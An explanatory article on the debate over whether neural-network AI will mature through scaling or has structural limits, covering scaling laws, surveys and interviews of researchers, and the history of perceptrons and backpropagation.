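# Will current AI methods mature, or are they fundamentally limited? A disagreement among AI researchers

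## What the two sides claim, and what counts as a limit

Nearly all of the best-known AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs that learn a task from large numbers of examples. They can do a wide range of work but still fail at some things that look simple. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about what such failures mean. Some think the technology is young, and that more data, more computation and better engineering will reduce its failures. Others think at least some of the failures come from how people build and train these systems, and will last until somebody builds them differently.

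A small experiment from 2026 shows how one failure can support both opinions. Yuval Levental drew grids of 15 by 15 cells, each cell either empty or filled, and made two pictures of every grid. One showed the cells as typed full stops and hash signs, the other as plain filled squares. Levental then asked models from three leading families to copy out the grid. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on language models and structured data, reports that the models got 84 to 91% of the cells right from the typed version and 60 to 73% from the squares. These scores overstate the models' ability, because many of the cells are empty and easy to get right. F1 scores, which cover only the filled cells and penalise both misses and false alarms, were 63 to 84% for the typed version and 29 to 39% for the squares. Levental worked alone and used the companies' consumer apps,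 so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Perhaps the training data contained a great deal of scanned text and very few bare grids. If so, adding grids to the data or training a larger model should close the gap. Another possible cause is the way these systems process pictures. A separate network, the image encoder, turns the picture into lists of numbers, and the language model works only from those numbers. Rezaee cites studies in which the encoder's output kept information that never reached the answer, and in which the weakness remained after researchers changed the encoder or the training objective. If that is the cause, training on more grids will improve performance on grids, but the same weakness will appear elsewhere.

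The *maturation view* is that current limitations are early-stage problems that more scale, data and engineering will shrink. The *structural view* is that some limitations follow from the design or training of current systems and need a different approach. A single trivial failure that never went away would technically make the structural view true, so the disagreement is only meaningful for failures that matter to somebody. People can also hold different views about different limitations, for example expecting factual errors to fade while doubting that systems built with the same methods will ever plan well.

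People who build AI are on both sides of the disagreement. Yann LeCun, who developed an important family of neural networks for images and led AI research at Meta for about a decade, holds that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives his reasons, which are that these models have no sensory input, cannot plan and lack a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation will change. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is now also a critic of language models, although defenders of scale often cite his 2019 essay. In it, he argued that general methods which exploit computation have beaten hand-built knowledge throughout seventy years of AI research. François Chollet, another critic, wrote Keras, a widely used library for building neural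 networks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is among the builders who lean the other way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### How current systems learn

A neural network consists of many connected numerical units. Training sets the strength of each connection, called its weight. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. In the older tradition of symbolic AI, people write most of the rules and logical statements.

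A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Greene (2026) describes this process, known as pretraining, in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model starts with random weights and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training procedure computes how badly the model predicted the real text, adjusts the weights to make that text more probable, and repeats. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model receives the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. At 10% the error would be 2.30, and at 100% it would be zero. The loss is the average of these errors over a long text.

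The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things without an example to copy, and rewards for good results adjust its weights. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, learn to do this mostly through reinforcement learning. Developers also surround the finished model with software that lets it act, for instance by running code. In Raschka's rough division, pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

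### Four meanings of "limit"

A critic's mildest claim is that one particular model has a limit, which its successor may not share. Even this claim can be too strong, because the same model may succeed with a different prompt. In a 2023 result that Rezaee lists, Zhou and colleagues raised a model's success rate on SCAN, a test of turning short commands into sequences of actions, from 16.2% to 99.7%. They kept the model's weights the same and changed only the prompt, so that the model broke each problem into smaller ones.

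A limit of scaling is a failure that remains no matter how much data, computation or size a developer adds to the same basic design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found something close to this in networks that calculate the forces between atoms. Networks with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage over plain ones as both grew, at least over the range tested. Developers can also run short of training text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public human text between 2026 and 2032, and it is an open question how far machine-generated text can replace it.

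Other claims concern an architecture, the plan for how a network's units connect. Most LLMs are transformers, whose central operation, attention, lets the model combine information from different places in the text. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that a single layer of standard attention, below a certain size, cannot solve three kinds of task that require combining facts, while a single layer of a modified form can solve all three. Real models stack many layers, and Rezaee points out that the proof does not cover them. Sensitivity to order is a better-established example. A standard LLM processes a list as a sequence, so shuffling the list can change the answer even when order is irrelevant. Egressy and Stühmer replaced two components of the transformer and proved that this removes the dependence on order. Structural critics can fairly call the dependence a design flaw, though defenders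 can just as fairly call the repair ordinary engineering.

The broadest claims apply to all learning from data. Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem establishes that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all possible tasks, so a learner that does well must rely on assumptions that happen to fit the world. The theorem applies to every learner, presumably including brains, and does not identify which tasks a given AI system will fail. Bender and Koller argue more narrowly that a system trained only on the form of language cannot acquire meaning. Their argument does not obviously apply to a model that also learns from images or from the results of its own actions.

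Much of the confusion comes from switching between these meanings. A critic sees one model fail at a task and concludes that LLMs cannot do it. When a newer model succeeds, a defender concludes from that one model that no structural limit exists.

### What the scaling law predicts

Claims about scaling have an unusually exact basis. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, chiefly the weights), and fitted a formula to their losses:

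L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The team used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. If both are ten times larger, it gives about 1.81.

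| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

Computation grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so each step down from Chinchilla takes a hundred times as much computation. Each step also halves the removable part of the loss, from 0.247 to 0.124 to 0.062. Both sides can quote this, because the improvement never stops but requires far more computation each time. A comparison with Gopher, an earlier model, shows the formula's practical value. Gopher took about as much computation as Chinchilla and had four times the parameters, but Hoffmann and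 colleagues found that Chinchilla beat it across a large range of tests.

The constants are out of date because they describe the models and training text of 2022. The exponents are not fixed either. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that theory would allow larger exponents and urged future work to raise them. If b were 0.5, ten times the data would divide the data penalty by 3.2, compared with 1.9 for the fitted exponent. The general pattern has lasted better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes loss as falling smoothly and predictably as computation, data and parameters increase.

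The pace over time has been less even. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's values, which are below 1, can be lower than Hoffmann's floor of 1.69 because a loss depends on the text that the model has to predict. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, but Raschka would like to see them plotted against computation. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from scale and how much from better methods.

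### What a lower loss leaves open

The formula predicts a model's average error on text, called its loss. It does not predict which abilities a lower loss will bring. Hoffmann and colleagues could compute that Chinchilla would have a slightly lower loss than Gopher, but they had to test it to learn that it scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

Abilities can also change while the loss stays the same. GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5, because of training done after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models whose weights anyone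 can download, ability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as ability at the frontier (52%, with a range of 35 to 75%). It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from GPT-4o's failures that only a larger model could do better, or that LLMs would always fail in the same way.

Steady improvement in a model's loss can look like a sudden jump in its test scores. If an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time passes about 11% of the time. At 90% per token it passes about 35% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many seemingly sudden abilities result from this all-or-nothing scoring, and that the jumps disappear under a finer measure. This partly explains the jumps, but it doesn't make it possible to predict which tests a model will pass next year.

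### Continuation or plateau

In a report for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by LLMs under human direction, Sarma and colleagues treat this gap as the central disagreement in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They call the two positions "continuation and sufficiency" and "plateau and insufficiency". People in the first camp point out that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and see no principled reason for them to fail. They expect current architectures, with tools and written-out reasoning, to be enough for AGI. Sarma and colleagues place Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in this camp.

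Views in the second camp vary. Some researchers think deep learning is sound but incomplete, and expect a better architecture or an added symbolic component to close the gap, perhaps in the 2030s or 2040s. Stronger sceptics, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, doubt that deep learning can close it at all. One version of the argument adds that current systems may also be unable to invent the architecture that would replace them.

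These positions overlap only partly with the maturation and structural views. RAND asks whether current methods will reach AGI. Someone could expect every failure known today to shrink and still doubt that these methods will get there, or could expect AGI to arrive with some odd weakness intact.

Sarma and colleagues look for deciding evidence in models that cost 10 billion dollars or more to train. A falling loss would settle little, because both camps expect test scores to keep rising. The informative tests are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, or require reasoning about causes or many dependent steps over a long period. Robust success on these tests would support the case for continuation. If models stayed brittle despite far more computation, the case for a missing ingredient would be stronger. Sarma and colleagues concede, however, that nobody has a reliable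 way to tell real generalisation from very good interpolation between training examples. For models trained on much of the internet, it is hard even to say what counts as new.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

Rezaee sorts the disputes over language models and structured data into four types, which also fit the wider argument. Some disagreements are *empirical*, meaning that each side has measurements, but they were taken under different conditions. Several groups reported that systems containing an LLM made good forecasts of time series, such as electricity demand. Tan and colleagues removed the LLM from three of these systems, and the forecasts were as good or better. More experiments under shared conditions can settle such a dispute.

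Others are *evaluative*, about whether a result would hold up if checked more closely. The developers of Tabula-8B, an LLM for spreadsheet-like tables, reported that it beat specialised programs by 5 to 15 percentage points when given only a few examples. Gorla and Puduppully later reached 92.2% of its average accuracy using the same underlying model with no training on tables, and found test material in Tabula-8B's training data. Most benchmarks in the area have had no comparable audit, so critics who distrust a high score and defenders who accept it may both be reasonable.

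In a *mechanistic* disagreement, researchers accept the same results but explain them differently. Rezaee works from the assumption that a network generally needs the relevant structure built into its computation. The best evidence against this comes from Mittal and colleagues, who had an ordinary transformer generate its predictions over several steps. On one kind of task where order should not matter, it matched and sometimes beat purpose-built designs. Levental's grid results are open to a similar dispute, because it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether thin training data or the link between encoder and language model is to blame.

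The *definitional* disagreements are the hardest to end because no measurement can help settle them. Some authors write that an LLM has replaced a specialised program once it does the program's job, even if it calls other software to do so. Rezaee uses "replaced" only when the LLM does the job through its own computation. "Current methods" is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an LLM fails on the filled squares, then succeeds by writing a short program that reads the pixels. A defender of the maturation view will say the LLM has overcome the failure. A structural critic can reply that the pixels were read by explicit code, which is what the critics had said was missing.

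## What AI researchers say in surveys and interviews

### The AAAI survey of 2025

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers doubt that scaling alone will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. Critics often cite this figure, and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* took it to mean that the field is pursuing AGI in the wrong way.

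Gizmodo's reading goes beyond what the question covered. A researcher can doubt that scaling is enough and still think that current methods are a large part of the answer. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, for example, only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically every important problem in their field, but 57% thought that recent large models were a significant step towards AGI.

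The wording is also loose. Reasoning models were new when AAAI ran its survey, and a respondent who regarded reinforcement learning as a new approach could have answered "unlikely" while expecting it to work. "Unlikely" could also mean a 5% chance to one respondent and a 35% chance to another. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel of 24 experienced researchers gave several reasons for doubt: current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously, lack a human-like memory for particular events, and have trouble with causes and the physical world. A structural critic would call these design flaws, while someone who expects current methods to mature could see them as problems to work on.

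Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Brookings presents the 76% as a share of all 475, but it may be a share of far fewer people, because AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

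The sample's tilt towards academics could plausibly have inflated the share of sceptical answers, but it would take a very large difference between corporate respondents and the others to reverse the result. Suppose that corporate respondents made up 19% of those who answered this question, and that only half of them gave the sceptical answer. About 82% of the others must then have given it, and a sample split evenly between the two groups would still have been about 66% sceptical.

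The date is a bigger problem. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so its respondents had seen only the first reasoning models and none of the mathematics results of 2026. No later survey appears to have repeated the question. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) introduces AAAI's follow-up, a series of video discussions among members of the report team. The 76% is decent evidence of what one research community thought in early 2025, but the same people might answer differently now.

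### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements and, unusually, how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT. Michael and colleagues analysed the answers of 327 people with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

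The statement about scaling made a strong claim, that existing techniques, given all the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. No other statement in the survey had a bigger gap between predicted and actual agreement.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
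|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should use more insights from fields such as linguistics | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

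Some of this could be an artefact. When people are unsure, their guesses spread across the whole scale, which pulls the average towards 50%, and every average guess in the table is either closer to 50% than the true figure or about equal to the true figure. But this does not explain other answers. Half of the respondents thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. The average guesses for these statements were 12 to 19 points too low, which put them further from 50% than the true figures. Respondents do seem to have thought that the field was more committed to scale than it was.

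Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what the research community believed. Companies were producing the most visible work, and 82% of respondents expected industry to write the most-cited papers of the next ten years. People could easily have mistaken the most prominent research for the most common opinion. Those who were completely sure of their guesses about the community's views had the largest average error.

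The sample may explain another part of the gap. It was 73% academic, and the United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional society. If respondents were picturing a field with a larger share of industry researchers than the sample had, their guesses may have been more accurate than they look.

The 17% in the 2022 survey and the 24% who did not give a sceptical answer in the AAAI survey do not establish a trend. The surveys had different respondents and covered different goals, and the 24% may include people with no opinion.

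### Expected dates have moved closer

Despite doubts about scaling, researchers have come to expect advanced AI sooner. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

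A journal published these results in October 2025, but the answers date from 2023, before the first reasoning models. Sarma and colleagues also note that framing the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the dates, because forecasts made by other methods have moved the same way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for some definitions of AGI have fallen from about 50 years away to about five.

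Survey results also depend on who replies. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from the early 2010s, Müller and Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited people in AI to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided, because a poll about the future of AI would otherwise attract people who already took the subject seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so that changes in the results are less likely to come from changes in who responds. The panel's first results, published in November 2025, provide only a baseline, and later rounds will show whether individual experts change their minds.

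Estimates also depend on the kind of expert asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study about the chance of a sharp acceleration, in which AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave it 8%, but their estimate rose to 18% for a scenario in which AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects. So the generalists seem to have doubted mostly that AI would get that good, and less that progress would accelerate if it did.

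These dates don't directly show what researchers think of current methods. A researcher who expects machines to surpass people in 2047 could also expect someone to invent a replacement for today's systems in the more than twenty years before then. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three archetypes according to their positions on three disputes: whether current approaches are sufficient, how quickly capabilities will grow, and how quickly society will adopt them. The date a person predicts for an AI-driven economy depends on all three, so two people can give the same year while disagreeing completely about scaling.

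### Interviews about method

Researchers can give their reasons more fully in interviews. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times. To choose topics, they used software to find recurring themes in about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts.

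One of the three main debates they found was about how to build AI. Positions range from a top-down approach, in which experts supply rules or structure, to a bottom-up approach, in which a system learns from data and becomes more capable as its developers add data and computation. People who all use neural networks still disagree about this.

A manager given the pseudonym Diana criticised the bottom-up approach by pointing to the COVID-19 pandemic. Many predictive models failed then, Diana said, because they relied on correlations that no longer held, and people in the field had stopped caring about experiments and models of cause and effect. Eoin, another participant, complained that colleagues wanted to "buy a bigger box" when a system failed, without really understanding the problem. But many participants thought further scaling was inevitable. Darius expected people to "keep pushing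 for the scale", whether or not it was a good idea. Charles compared writing prompts for a model to a salesperson getting useful answers from a client by asking the right questions.

These arguments mostly address different questions. Diana claimed that a system that only observes cannot learn causes. Darius predicted what developers will do, and both could be right. Charles's point is closer to the maturation view, because it implies that people can get more out of existing systems by using them better. The participants also did not divide neatly into believers and sceptics. Diana, the sharpest critic of the method, also said of a chatbot in 2023, "It blows my mind what that thing can do."

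Anthis and colleagues found that optimists were drawn to the idea of "emergent abilities", skills that appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Critics preferred to describe LLMs as "stochastic parrots", which repeat human language without understanding it. Phrases like these spread easily because they are simple, but people lose much of the original argument when they repeat them.

The interviews cannot show how common either opinion is. Anthis recruited participants through LinkedIn events about AI, and more of them were managers or data scientists than researchers. Anthis also coded the transcripts alone. The study is more useful as a record of how practitioners reason, and it suggests that many of them base their arguments about methods on failures and successes in their own work.

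### Explaining who believes what

Each side has a ready explanation for the other's opinion. Builders have something to sell, and critics have spent their careers on rival methods.

There is some evidence that commercial interest affects researchers' views. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Academics were also more likely to favour borrowing from neighbouring sciences (85% to 68%). But these are opinions about companies and research priorities, and the link to beliefs about scaling looks weaker. None of the ten strongest correlations the survey found between respondents' backgrounds and their opinions connects working in industry with believing that scaling is enough. The weakest of the ten is 0.19, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation.

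Respondents' location made more difference on a related question. In the United States, 61% thought that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. The industry group had only about 72 people, most of whom published research as part of their jobs. Their answers are a poor guide to the beliefs of executives or investors, who have far more money at stake.

AAAI's results on reasoning reflect the critics' stake in rival methods. Nearly 62% of respondents estimated that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, and about 25% said at least 75%. It is hard to say what half-symbolic reasoning would look like, especially now that LLMs write and run code. Respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and 79% of them said the topic was relevant to their own research. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, warns of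 the same self-selection there. Three-quarters of those who answered thought embodiment was important for the future of AI, and about as many said it was relevant to their own work.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 303 researchers from several fields for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Only 29% regarded current language systems as intelligent, but this opinion was more common among the 16% whose research goal was to build intelligent systems. Neither result proves that interests shape beliefs, because people also choose to work on methods they already find promising, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. Opinions were also only loosely grouped. The strongest cluster that Michael and colleagues found, which they named "scaling maximalism", accounted for less than 12% of the variation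 in answers.

A less personal explanation comes from the sociology of expectations, in which researchers such as Harro van Lente study how promises about a technology attract money and people long before anyone can test them. Those who accept the money then have to work towards the promise, and outsiders take their work as a sign that the promise is credible. The gap between 17% and 47% is good evidence for this in AI, since respondents apparently inferred that their colleagues believed in scaling when most did not. Researchers can also persuade themselves. Jensen, whom the Computing Community Consortium quotes in a discussion of future AI research, said that in every science "the current paradigm always seems like the final one", because people concentrate on exploiting it and overlook what it does badly.

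Claims that AI will soon be dangerously powerful can encourage people to build it, as one case shows. Anthis and colleagues cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start the company. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI development.

This affects how much weight investment should carry as evidence. Sarma and colleagues count it as a real signal because investors make informed bets and can lose their money. But if optimistic forecasts helped raise the money, the investment does not independently confirm those forecasts. The forecasts could still be right, and the money can pay for the research that makes them come true.

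The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a different pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The engineers who built the systems knew their weaknesses and had doubts. Opponents of the missiles also had doubts. The most confident people were in between, committed to the technology but not involved in making it. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest in the middle. If it holds for AI, the people most convinced that current methods will mature should be enthusiastic users, managers and investors, and the people who train the models should be more cautious.

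Simon, a salesperson, told Anthis and colleagues that some clients had IT departments that were sure they could build a better chatbot themselves. A couple of them called theirs a "God bot". When Simon's team tried the one at a bank, it could not understand the message "My laptop is broken". This is only an anecdote, and Simon was selling a competing product.

Other evidence points the other way. Sarma and colleagues list leaders of the top AI laboratories among the forecasters who, as of early 2026, expected AGI within one to four years. These leaders are close to the technology but also have to raise money for it, so their place on MacKenzie's curve is unclear. A proper test would compare respondents by how closely they work with large models, and none of the published results discussed here does that. Sarma and colleagues also observe that experts who share a background, an employer and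 a set of data often disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. These experts have similar commercial interests and are similarly close to the technology, so none of these explanations accounts for their disagreement.

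## Perceptrons: a proved limit of one kind of neural network

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, is one of the few AI systems with a proved limit. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) showed that such machines cannot practically recognize certain simple patterns. Their proofs cover only one type of neural network, but for more than a decade many researchers took them as a reason to give up on neural networks altogether.

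### How the perceptron learned

*The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a network with three kinds of unit. Sensory units form a "retina" and switch on when light falls on them. Each association unit receives signals from a few points on the retina through fixed, largely random connections. Response units give the answer. In the version that became standard, a response unit multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Learning changes only these weights.

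The Mark I, the machine Rosenblatt's team built, had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units, according to Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Each adjustable weight was an electrical dial with its own motor, and the machine filled a room.

In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule for adjusting the weights. If a unit gives the right answer, its weights stay the same. If it stays silent when it should fire, every weight on an active input goes up by a small fixed amount. If it fires when it should stay silent, those weights go down by the same amount. The change in a weight is r(t − o)v, where r is the step size, t is the correct answer, o is the unit's answer and v is the input. The values of t, o and v are always 0 or 1.

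Suppose a unit with two inputs should fire only when both are on (logical "and"). It starts with weights of 0.3 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5. When only the second input is on, the sum is 0.6 and the unit fires wrongly. Training with a step of 0.2 lowers the second weight to 0.4 and leaves the first unchanged because its input was off. The unit now gets all four combinations of inputs right.

Rosenblatt also proved that this rule reaches a solution after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights, if some set of weights can do the task. Marvin Minsky did not believe this result at first but later expressed great admiration for it. He also began to wonder about tasks that no set of weights can do.

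### What people expected of it

The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented it to the press in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names and, after one more difficult step, translate speech.

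The demonstration was more modest. A simulated perceptron was shown squares on the left or right of its field of view and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. Olazaran points out that it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random positions. It classed two figures as similar when they covered many of the same points on the retina, regardless of shape.

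Rosenblatt knew about such weaknesses. He admitted in the 1958 paper that a command such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult for the perceptron, and that relationships of this kind seemed to require a system "more advanced in principle". He had also made a structural argument against earlier brain models, which were made of logic circuits. Supporters expected refinement to fix the models' faults, but he answered that mere refinement "can never account for biological intelligence".

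### Four inequalities

"Exclusive or" is the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a single unit could compute it, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold T. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

- With neither input on, it stays silent: 0 ≤ T
- With only the first input on, it fires: w₁ > T
- With only the second input on, it fires: w₂ > T
- With both inputs on, it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ T

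Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2T. Adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2T. These contradict each other, so there are no suitable weights for training to find.

Researchers knew this long before 1969. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins, which Olazaran quotes, used "exclusive or" as its example and called the limits of single-layer networks "extremely severe".

A single threshold unit that reads two inputs directly cannot compute "exclusive or", but Rosenblatt's full perceptron can if it has the right fixed wiring. Short histories often omit this distinction and say that the perceptron could not compute the function. In *reading perceptron book*, Liu writes it as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. An association unit connected to both inputs can compute the product x₁x₂, which equals 1 only when both are on. To find a limit of the whole machine, Minsky and Papert had to ask how much of the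 retina an association unit would need to be connected to.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

They defined the *order* of a perceptron as the largest number of points that any one association unit takes as input. They wanted the order to stay small because the design was attractive for combining many simple local observations, and it loses that advantage if one unit needs the whole picture as input.

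*Parity* is whether the number of lit points is odd or even. With two points, it is the same as "exclusive or". Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives input from every point on the retina.

A figure is *connected* if it is all in one piece. The order required to decide this grows without limit as the retina grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron already needs association units that each take input from many hundreds of points, and adding more units with fewer inputs does not help.

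A simpler argument applies when each association unit receives input from only a small circle of the retina. The figure is three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both links go up, the bottom bar is cut off, and if both go down, the top bar is. The figure is in one piece only when one link goes up and the other goes down, so the problem is "exclusive or" again. No association unit receives input from both ends, so the total reaching the response unit is one number that depends on the left end, plus one that depends on the right end, plus a constant. The four conditions then contradict each other as before.

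Minsky and Papert stressed that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people are bad at them too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The reply is fair if the aim is to imitate human perception, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a machine to solve the problems.

All of these results concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more layers, and they called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". It was certainly wrong, but that description seems a little harsh because Minsky and Papert presented it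 as a guess.

### Adding a hidden unit, and training it

A hidden unit sits between the inputs and the output. Olazaran describes a network that computes "exclusive or" with just one hidden unit. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit and directly to the output unit, all with weights of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

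| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Sum at output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

More layers also remove the need for a unit connected to every point. Copies of this small network can compute parity by combining pairs of points, then pairs of the results, and so on. Nine rounds are enough for the 400 points of the Mark I's retina, and no unit needs more than three inputs.

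Here, though, a person chose the weights. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct output, but the training data don't specify the correct output for a hidden unit. In 1962, Rosenblatt listed training the connections into hidden units among the open problems. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, which had its own learning rule for single-layer networks, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, also failed.

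*Backpropagation*, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought to wide attention in 1986, gave researchers a practical way to train multilayer networks. It generalises the rule that Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, which corrects weights in proportion to the size of the error. One change was to replace the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in a weight has a small effect on the error, which can be computed with calculus. With a hard threshold, such a change usually has no effect on the output, so it doesn't show which direction is better.

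The procedure runs the network forwards, measures the error at the output and works backwards. To find a hidden unit's error signal, it takes the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds into, multiplies it by the weight of the connection between them and adds up the results. It then multiplies this total by the slope of the hidden unit's curve, which measures how much the unit's output changes for a small change in its input. If d is this error signal, the change in a weight is r·d·v. This has the same form as Rosenblatt's rule, with d in place of t − o.

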